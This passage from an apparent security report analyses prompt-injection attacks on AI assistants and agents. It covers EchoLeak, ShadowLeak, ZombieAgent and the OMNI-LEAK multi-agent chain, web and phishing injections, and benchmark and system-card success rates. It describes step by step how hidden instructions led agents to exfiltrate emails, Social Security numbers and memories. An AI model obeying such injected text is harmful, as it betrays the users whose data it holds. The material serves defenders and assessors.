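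Reddy and Gujral also consider which defences would have worked, though they only studied public documents and did not try the attack. Their conclusions are not entirely consistent. In the text, they argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, using only internal sources by default does not stop the zero-click leak, while a strict list of approved image sites does. Microsoft already had such a list, and the attack went through a site on it. The argument in the text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context can't influence the answer.

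The repair did not end leaks from the product. In June 2026 Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 to SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security firm Varonis had found in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that one click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have given an attacker the victim's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to flag the link because the address belonged to Microsoft.

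### ShadowLeak, a repair and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT has had a similar series of leaks, and researchers got round a fix within months. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent in February 2025. A user gives the agent a subject, and it spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents before it writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other services. It can then read private mail, including messages from strangers, and open web pages in the same task, which gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

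Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security firm exploited this. Its researchers, playing the attacker, put a genuine-looking personnel email in a test mailbox and sent a second email with instructions that could be hidden from a human reader. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages. It took the employee's name and address from the first and, as the second instructed, opened one of the researchers' URLs with those details in it.

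The agent at first refused to send personal data. It identified a plain request as malicious, and it also refused when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. Later versions of the email sometimes worked. The researchers could see parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them work out why an attempt had failed and change the next one. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version "in repeated tests" but does not give the number of tests. The rate shows that the researchers had found a reliable attack on that version of the agent, but it doesn't measure how likely an attacker's first email was to succeed.

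Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it had received them, without adding anything. This dealt with the method used in ShadowLeak, where the agent had put the stolen name and address into the URL.

On 26 September Radware reported that it had got round the restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* again makes ChatGPT leak private data when the user asks it to do something with Gmail, but ChatGPT never alters an address. BugCrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

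The new attack also used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which made it leak data in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking a chat that used a connected service from also using the memory, but the block worked in only one direction. The researchers also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to each address. In another test, they changed a medical history that ChatGPT had stored, which led it to give harmful advice.

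#### Why closing one channel was not enough

In its first restriction, OpenAI assumed that data leaves inside an altered web address. But the owner of a website can also see which pages a visitor opens and in what order. If a model's choice of page depends on a private fact, the owner can learn something about that fact from the choice, even if no address is altered. One choice between two pages can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model that can make many choices can reveal more.

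Data can leave through anything that the model can influence and an attacker can observe. A developer who blocks one method has to find the others before an attacker does. The repair was still worthwhile, because it stopped the simpler attack and forced the researchers to find another. But an assessor can't rule out web access as a channel just because a vendor has blocked one way of using it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) later described a broader rule, under which an agent may automatically open only addresses that a separate web index has already recorded. The index finds public pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations, so addresses in it are unlikely to include one user's secrets. If an address is not in the index, the agent has to look for another site or the user sees a warning first. OpenAI rejected a simple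 list of trusted sites because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and because the list would cause frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them.

The post, dated 28 January, doesn't mention either Radware attack or identify the rule as the December fix. The protection it describes is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page the agent opens can still contain harmful instructions.

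OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url as a mechanism for detecting when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. The system then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. Showing the user the actual data is more useful than a general warning, since a home address in a request for a weather page is plainly out of place.

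Tenable, like Radware, found such leaks. Its report *HackedGPT* describes several flaws in ChatGPT that could expose a user's memories and chat history. Some of these flaws were present when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5. In some cases, the user only had to ask ChatGPT a question for an attack to work.

### Theft from the provider's own servers

The data in EchoLeak left through the employee's browser, while in ShadowLeak it left from OpenAI's servers, which greatly changes what the victim's company can see.

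Many companies send their employees' web traffic through a gateway that blocks or records suspicious addresses, and run monitoring software on employees' computers. Both depend on the traffic starting on a company computer or crossing the company's network. In ShadowLeak, the employee's computer only exchanges messages with ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers read the mailbox over their own connection to Gmail and open the attacker's address, so this traffic never passes through the company's gateway. KBI Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover* reports that the later attack likewise produced no logs on the user's device and no alerts from the company's security tools.

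The attacker could also use a wider range of addresses. OpenAI limits the sites from which a browser can load images for ChatGPT, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that the Deep Research agent could open from the server before the repair.

The theft leaves some evidence. The attacker's email is still in the mailbox, although its instructions may be invisible on screen, and the provider can record which addresses its agent opens. Radware therefore goes a little too far in quoting its chief technology officer, David Aviv, as saying that there was "no way for victims to know" about the theft. But a company would have to know that something had happened before it looked for the email, and it would have to get the provider's records. Radware also sells protection for AI agents, so it gains if companies conclude that their existing tools are useless, but its description of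 where the traffic goes is sound.

EchoLeak would also have been hard to spot, because the employee's browser contacted a Microsoft Teams address, which looks normal in a company that uses Teams all day.

### OMNI-LEAK: theft through several agents

Some companies divide the work between several agents. An orchestrator agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. For example, one specialist might look up a customer and another might send the customer a message. No specialist needs both the private data and a way to send it out, but this separation doesn't necessarily remove the danger.

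Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement with two specialists. One turned questions into database queries and the other sent email. The database had a public table about employees and a private table with their US Social Security numbers, and only privileged users could reach the private one. An attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker, who has no access to the private table, puts an injection in a text field of the public table.
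2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the injection along with Mark's record and retrieves all the Social Security numbers.
4. Its reply to the orchestrator contains the numbers and an instruction to send them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator passes the instruction to the email agent, which sends them.

The access control works correctly throughout. It allows the query because the person asking has the right to see the private table. The researchers don't specify how the text gets into the database. A junior employee might enter it, or a customer might submit a complaint that the company's software files automatically.

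They wrote ten attacks in two versions, one for an attacker who knows how the database is organised and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database and ran each combination ten times, which makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs for each model. A run counted as a success only if the right data arrived at the right address. The table gives the average number of questions for each successful theft, with the range across the three databases:

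| Model | Attacker knows the database | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest; no thefts in the others | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Keeping the database's structure secret helped only a little against the two weakest models. The database's size made no consistent difference, although the largest one tested had only 100 rows per table, far fewer than a real company's. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates matter less than how they changed with the arrangement of the agents.

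Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main test and often identified the injection as suspicious. But when it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the specialists, thefts succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in its reply, so Claude never received the wording that might have alerted it. An assessor therefore can't judge such a system by its strongest model and should pay most attention to the one that reads outsiders' text.

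Claude also failed in a setup without an email agent, where the attack copied the private numbers into the public table. When the attacker didn't know the database, the attack worked for between 1 in 500 and 1 in 78 questions, depending on the database. The researchers suggest that Claude's training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses, but they did not test this.

Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one theft per 500 questions could leak data from a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, for a total of 500. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − (499/500)<sup>500</sup>, or about 63%. But the estimate also assumes that every question comes from a privileged user and retrieves the poisoned record. If only ten of the 100 people can see the private table, they would take 50 days to ask 500 questions, and it would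 take longer to reach the same risk if most of those questions were about other records.

The attacks also made the system worse at answering ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all of them correctly without an injection, but between 62% and 76% with one in the database. An employee who asks about Mark's department and gets a demand for an audit instead may report it, so complaints about odd answers are worth the security team's attention.

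### Checks for an assessor

#### Whose permissions does the search use?

The assessor should find out which account appears in the storage system's own records when an employee asks the assistant a question. If it is a service account, the assessor should next examine the code that limits the results to what the employee may see, and should not count an instruction to the model as such code.

A simple test is to put a harmless document containing an invented code word in a folder that an ordinary employee can't open, then log in as that employee and ask the model about the code word. The assessor should check the search results as well as the answer, because the model may have received the document but not mentioned it. This test can't find sensitive files that everyone has permission to open, such as a misplaced salary spreadsheet. To find those, the assessor can log in as a new employee,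 search for words such as "salary", "diagnosis" and "password", and have the files' owners decide who should see them.

In a system with several agents, the assessor should repeat the test for each agent that can search, because one may use the employee's permissions and another those of a service account.

#### Can one request mix outsiders' text with private records?

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and OMNI-LEAK all required the system to handle the attacker's text and the private data during the same task. An assessor can check for this without writing an injection. The assessor emails an employee from an outside account about a subject that an internal document also covers, such as the date of an office move. The employee then asks the assistant about the move. If the search returns both the email and the document, an outsider's text can enter the model's context alongside private records.

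Reddy and Gujral recommend sorting sources into levels of trust and using only one level for each answer. The assistant would use internal sources by default and outside ones only when the user asks for them. It could still summarise a supplier's email, but it wouldn't search the company's files in the same request. Users would lose some convenience, since comparing a supplier's offer with an internal budget requires both kinds of source.

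The labels also need checking, and they should depend on who could have written each field. In OMNI-LEAK, the poisoned text was in the company's own database, so a rule that treats everything in that database as internal would have let it through.

#### What would the logs show?

An assessor can take a known attack and work out which records would have revealed it. For EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, they would probably have been these:

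| Record | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Company's mail system | An email from an outsider | An email from an outsider |
| Employee's computer and the company's network | A request to a Microsoft Teams address | A conversation with ChatGPT |
| Provider's record of the assistant's work, if it keeps one | The email among the retrieved documents, and the image in the answer | The emails the agent read, and the address it opened |

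Only the provider's record connects the outsider's email to the data that left. The assessor should ask the provider whether it keeps such a record, for how long, and whether the customer can read it. The record should list the sources behind each answer, every tool call and every address opened, including those of images that the user's browser loads. To check the provider's reply, the assessor can have the assistant read one email and open one harmless web page, then request the record of that session and look for both.

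## Judging whether an attacker needs malware or a zero-day

The claim that an attacker needs neither malware nor a zero-day is easier to test as three separate statements:

- No malicious program runs. If this is true, antivirus software has nothing to find.
- The attacker uses no unknown software flaw. If this is true, there may be nothing for the software's maker to discover and patch.
- The attack takes little technical skill. If this is true, many more people can try it.

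An attack can fit one statement but not another. For example, ShadowLeak ran no malicious program, but Radware's researchers had to rewrite their email repeatedly before the agent followed its instructions.

### Why prompt injection is not a zero-day

A zero-day is named for the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw. OpenAI has known about prompt injection since May 2022, and the public has known since September 2022, so the weakness itself doesn't fit NIST's or the NCSC's definition.

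Like a zero-day, the AI Now Institute's attack on coding agents is dangerous because users have no complete patch to install. An ordinary zero-day becomes less dangerous once the maker publishes a fix and people install it. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports the institute's view that there is no patch to wait for against its attack, because the weakness is in the design.

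A specific route through a product can still be a zero-day. When Aim Labs found EchoLeak, Microsoft didn't know that its filter missed some forms of link or that a Teams service would pass data to an outside server. A criminal who had found the route first would have had a zero-day in Copilot. The flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's repair closed that route, but language models can still follow instructions in an email.

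Whether an attack counts as needing a zero-day can also depend on what the vendor accepts as a flaw. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports about hostile projects because the developer had chosen to trust the folder. An attacker can use such behaviour whether or not the vendor accepts it as a flaw, so the number of zero-days is a poor measure of how exposed an agent is.

### Sorting the cases

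The table applies the three statements to attacks from the earlier sections:

| Case | No malicious program runs | No unknown software flaw | Little skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | True | False, strictly: Meta apparently didn't know that the address check was missing | True |
| EchoLeak | True | False | False |
| AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder | False: its purpose was to install a malicious package | True | Partly true |
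| Plugin4Shell | False: the attacker substitutes malicious code | False | False |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | False | Unclear | False |
| Hidden instruction in a Brazilian petition | True | True | True |

Only the petition fits all three, and the court's system blocked it. The Instagram takeovers come closest among the attacks that did confirmed harm. The thieves mostly just had to ask, although some also disguised their location or altered a photo. But the takeovers relied on a bug that Meta apparently hadn't found, a missing check in its own service. People rarely call that kind of bug a zero-day, but it fits the definition.

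The AGENTS.md attack began as plain text. According to Help Net Security, the file contained 13 kilobytes of mundane guidance, which took more effort to write than a one-line instruction. Forever's own version for Claude Code captured a login token without running any code on the victim's computer, so the same method can work without malware.

Finding EchoLeak took a professional research team, but anyone with a copy of a working email could have sent it. Once somebody shares an attack, using it can take much less skill than finding it did, until the vendor blocks it.

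The entry for the extension is unclear because a tampered copy can reach a marketplace through a stolen account or a software flaw. In the Plugin4Shell attack, the flaw is used only to install the malicious plugin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that the plugin already has the user's permissions once installed, so it needs no second flaw to gain more access.

### Social engineering and intruders without malware

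Prompt injection has more in common with social engineering, in which an attacker persuades a person to misuse their access. A caller who gets a clerk to read out a customer's address by pretending to be from head office uses no malware or software flaw. The security firm Zscaler compares phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages, with injecting instructions into what an agent reads. According to TechRadar, researchers at Forever similarly say that an agent following a hostile AGENTS.md file is working as designed, just like a browser displaying a phishing page.

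If the comparison between language models and clerks is right, attacks without malware or a zero-day are not new. As with the models, no patch can stop clerks from being deceived, so companies limit what one clerk can do alone and have staff check requests by calling back on a number they already know.

An attacker has some advantages against a model that they would not have against a clerk. A model without a saved memory starts each session with no record of earlier attempts, while a clerk who has refused a suspicious caller may recognise the next call. Thousands of companies may also use the same version of a model, so wording that works at one may work at many, whereas clerks differ from one another. An attacker can often test the attack on their own copy of the product, and can hide the malicious text from everyone except the model.

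A hijacked agent also resembles an intruder who brings no malware. Such intruders log in with a stolen password and use the administration tools already on the computer, a practice known as living off the land. Their commands, like the agent's tool calls, look like an employee's because they come from legitimate programs under a real account. But the intruder has to get into the account first, while an agent hijacked by indirect prompt injection is already logged in and fetches the attacker's text itself. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security firm Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine that "the agent already has the permissions it needs."

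The malicious versions of Nx combined the two methods, since they were malware that used the AI tools already on the developer's computer.

### The Ox Security survey

Ox's *Plug and Pray* report, from November 2026, supplies the broadest figures for the claim that attackers can do without malicious code. Between July and October the firm examined 542,207 open-source components in four groups: packages from npm and from PyPI, its equivalent for the Python language, MCP servers, and skills for agents. It flagged the suspicious ones and recorded what was wrong with them. Tool poisoning in the table means putting hostile instructions in a tool's description:

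| Problem, as a share of flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs when someone installs or loads the component | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills.

These are shares of only the components that Ox flagged. About 22% of the MCP servers it flagged contained injected or poisoned text, but a company can't use that figure to estimate how likely a randomly chosen server is to be hostile. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged. Snyk, another security firm, examined 3,984 skills from a public library called ClawHub and confirmed malicious instructions in 76, or 1.9% of all those it examined.

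The 0% for skills probably reflects their format. A skill is mostly text that an agent reads, so it may have no installation step in which code could run. But that text can still make an agent download and run a program. Snyk lists skills that fetch commands or further instructions from external sources while the agent works, so an attack that looks like pure text in Ox's count could end with malware.

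Ox sells security products and benefits if companies decide their current tools are out of date. In its report, however, Ox says malicious code is still a major threat and finds injected text more common in only some of the four groups.

### Prompt injections on the public web

Surveys of components show what attackers publish for agents to install. Other researchers have looked for injections on ordinary web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, describe a large search:

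1. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites.
2. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.
3. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This gave 31,206 matches in all.
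4. They grouped the matches, inspected them and removed those that only discussed or quoted an injection.

This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The Common Crawl part contained 12,075 of them, on 9,676 pages and 285 sites, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000. Copying was common, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections.

The researchers then judged what each injection was for. Some had more than one purpose:

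| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's rules | 13 | 10 |

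In the Common Crawl part, site operators put 80.6% of the injections in their own content, and many of these operators wanted to keep automated collectors away. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to obtain secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as to delete files or database tables.

To test whether models would follow the injections, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of them, presented each page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models whose internals are not public in 0.6%. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in only 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. The complete response shows where the text was hidden, but it was so long that a quarter of those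 runs ended in an error.

In six runs, a model warned about the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the experiment measures the injections' effect on summaries, not whether an agent would have paid money or deleted anything.

Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, search-engine promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and a few attempts at theft or destruction, most of them simple. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the absolute increase could be large or small.

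#### Pages that ask agents for money

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, reports on prompt injection payloads that the security firm Forcepoint found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of them. One contained a PayPal link with instructions for paying $5,000, and another contained instructions to delete files. A milder one would have made an AI credit a named consultant and recommend hiring him.

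Sewani argues that the exact amount and steps in the PayPal text suggest it was ready for use in a real attack. Another text, requesting an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another), may have come from an exercise, because it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Forcepoint found the texts in place, but the published account reports no victims.

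Zscaler found two campaigns with a more plausible commercial purpose, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The attackers first pushed their pages up the search results. One page imitated the documentation of a Python package, and its hidden text instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence and paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text was meant to make agents rank it as the genuine site.

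Zscaler tested both pages on its own agent with 26 models. Four made the payment. Two models judged the fake DeBank page legitimate, but none did when Zscaler gave them the real site for comparison.

Evidence that the payment page harmed anyone is weak. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, claims that the campaigns caused financial losses. But SC Media reports that the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the page. The attackers also used the site to cheat human developers, so even a matching payment might not have come from an agent. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

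#### Phishing emails for a person and an assistant

Attackers have also begun to write phishing emails that target the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a campaign that the security firm Barracuda described on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, which email filters have trouble inspecting. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or a stolen password. The email also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent and draw their attention back to it.

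In this case the injection helps deliver an ordinary attack, and the attacker may still need malware. Another email that Barracuda describes could work without malware. Hidden text in an invoice was meant to make the assistant add to its summary a task telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The employee would then send the money to the attacker.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account mentions no victims. In a laboratory test for Forcepoint, Gibney tried hidden text on a single email summariser, and it worked every time (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). But the summariser had no protection against injections, so the result is a poor guide to how commercial assistants would behave.

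### Reasons to doubt the claim

Most of the injections that researchers have found on the web are crude. They often begin with an order to ignore previous instructions, and the commercial models in the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues obeyed five times in 800 runs. But the researchers searched for well-known phrases, so they were bound to find crude injections. The EchoLeak email was written as ordinary business instructions and might not have matched any of those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their counts a lower bound for this reason, and add that a site could show its injection only to AI visitors.

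The lack of confirmed victims is also weaker evidence than it looks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak showed that only the provider's records may connect an attacker's email to the stolen data. Some thefts could therefore go unnoticed, though this doesn't show that any have happened.

Conventional attacks remain common. The tampered Claude Code extension and the fake Solidity extension were both ordinary malware. Connected models also run on software with ordinary flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* reports that Reco, which sells AI security, tracked 637 published vulnerabilities in agents and language-model tools. The monthly average rose from fewer than five in 2023 and 2024 to about 29 since January 2025. These figures count flaws rather than attacks, and more people are now looking for flaws. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could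 be a vector for supply chain* reports Ox's claim that a flaw in the Model Context Protocol itself lets attackers run commands on vulnerable servers.

Some incidents are just authorisation failures, as Meta says the Instagram takeovers were. Reco examined 500 MCP servers and found that just over a quarter accepted connections over a network, and half of those did not require authentication. An attacker who can reach such a server can call its tools directly, without having to manipulate a model.

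Other demonstrations assume that the attacker can already run code, as NVIDIA acknowledges of its attack on Codex.

The doubts count heavily against the claim that attackers no longer need malware or software flaws, but they don't refute the weaker claim that some attackers can succeed without either. An owner therefore has to keep installing updates and scanning for malware, and control what an agent may do even when no scanner raises an alarm.

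### What malware scanners miss

A malware scanner compares files with known malicious code or watches programs for suspicious behaviour. It can still stop part of an attack that begins as text. Forever's software blocked the package named in the AGENTS.md file, which the firm's researchers described as routine for a known bad package. But Forever's version of the attack for Claude Code only had to change settings, so a list of bad packages would not have stopped it.

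Malicious code may also be absent from a project when it is scanned. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a GitHub project from 0DIN in which a scan would have found no malicious code. The project contained ordinary setup instructions and a package that failed on first use. The error message directed the agent to a setup command, which fetched the attacker's code from outside the project.

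Ox reports that 67% of the MCP servers ran on their publishers' machines, where customers can't scan the code. Comparing a server with an earlier, clean version would often be impossible too, since 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw.

Logs are more useful for tools than for skills. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an analysis by Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. A company can record what an agent sends to an MCP server and what the server returns. It can also record that the agent loaded a skill, but if the agent later deletes a file, the company can only guess which sentence in the skill led to the deletion.

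Scanning for hostile text instead of hostile code is difficult because ordinary documents also contain commands. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test with 500 README files, the introductory guides that programmers put in their projects. The researchers added an instruction to send private files to an outsider, and agents obeyed it in up to 85% of cases. Scanners with fixed rules often flagged harmless files. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed some of the instructions, especially in linked documents. Fifteen people each read three of the files, and none identified the attack.

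Even text addressed to an AI can be harmless. A report on web injections by Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands quoted in it. A filter that looks for text addressed to AI agents could flag this request as an attack.

False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day and 10 of them contain an injection. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others produces about 500 false alarms a day. Staff checking the flagged emails would open more than 50 harmless ones for each real attack.

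Some scanners, including the one in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), now combine fixed rules with language models that judge what a skill is for. The models can recognise a hostile instruction in unfamiliar wording, but an injection may mislead them too.

Hidden text is another possible signal. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of the injections on the web were invisible to a human visitor, and suggest that filters look for hidden text. Such a filter would miss the AGENTS.md file, which anyone could open and read. To check whether a company's own tools notice an instruction file, an assessor can put a harmless one in a test project, start the agent there and see whether the file appears in any alert or log.

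## Testing whether a system can be hijacked

A scanner may show that hostile text has reached a system, but not whether the model would follow it. To find that out, a tester attacks a copy of the system and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### How a test is built

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a standard test of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel service and a bank, and has 97 tasks for an agent to do. One run goes roughly like this:

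1. The tester pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injected goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
2. The tester puts the attack text in something the agent will read during the task, such as the bill.
3. The agent works with simulated tools. A transfer changes the test bank's records, and nobody loses money.
4. Conventional code checks whether the agent finished the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

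The tester also runs each user task without an attack, to learn how good the agent is at its ordinary work.

The separate checks matter because a run can end in four ways:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes the user's task | The agent ignored the attack | The user gets what they asked for and may notice nothing |
| Agent doesn't finish it | The agent stopped or got confused | The attacker's goal replaced the user's |

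An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% and be useless. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give results that show how misleading the attack rate can be by itself. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, with text imitating the markers that separate the parts of a conversation:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack |
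|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| PIPETTE, the researchers' own training method | 1.43% | 58.10% |

PromptGuard let almost no attacks through, but it discards any document it flags, along with the information the agent needed. A buyer who saw only the attack rates would choose it over a method that let the agent finish more than three times as many tasks. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both attack and task completion rates for a defence outside the model. No attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent finished 76.10% of user tasks under attack.

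### What an AgentDojo score is worth now

Current models do well against AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without any added defence, and they resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in AgentDojo and two similar tests. They did much worse when the hostile text came from a source they normally take guidance from. On average, they resisted only 56.67% of attacks in skill files, and 62.10% and 75.86% in two tests that used hostile MCP tools.

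AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them. An attack in a skill file is also harder to defend against than one in a web page, because the agent is supposed to follow most of what the file contains. Agent data injection, described earlier, worked far more often on AgentDojo's tasks than the attack instructions that came with the test.

AgentDojo can still expose a weak model. He and colleagues tried ready-made attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 47.29% succeeded. The test is therefore useful for rejecting systems that score badly, but the rest still need harder tests.

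### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 63% in a hundred, and more than 99% in five hundred.

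Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a test contains 100 tasks, and an attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after a hundred tries at each task, because repeating the attack doesn't change the result on any task. Whenever some tasks are easier to hijack than others, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed.

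An attacker who learns from each failure, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak, can do better than the formula predicts. The system's owner can also respond, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages.

### Results in system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards give success rates for more than one attempt, so they can be compared with the formula. The table uses figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

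| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, working on screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction each time, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. But the measured rate still rises steeply with the number of attempts, so a reader who saw only the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 would badly underestimate the chance that an attacker with a hundred tries succeeds.

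The rows come from different tests, so together they don't track progress on a single measure. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the test in the Opus 5 card with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and working on screen. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

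The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, reports hijacking success rates that vary widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The passage that Schneier on Security quotes from July's Opus 5 card gives the number of attempts but doesn't mention safeguards.

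Anthropic's July comparison also covers its competitors. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among competitors' models, at 16.5%. Anthropic helped build the test, and a developer may, even unintentionally, prepare its own models better for a test it knows well. The July figures also don't cover Anthropic's newest model, Opus 5.5, which came out later.

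The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on web-browsing agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small risk. If attacks had a 1% chance of succeeding in each scenario, a tester running 129 independent scenarios would still see no successes about 27% of the time.

### Success rates for coding agents

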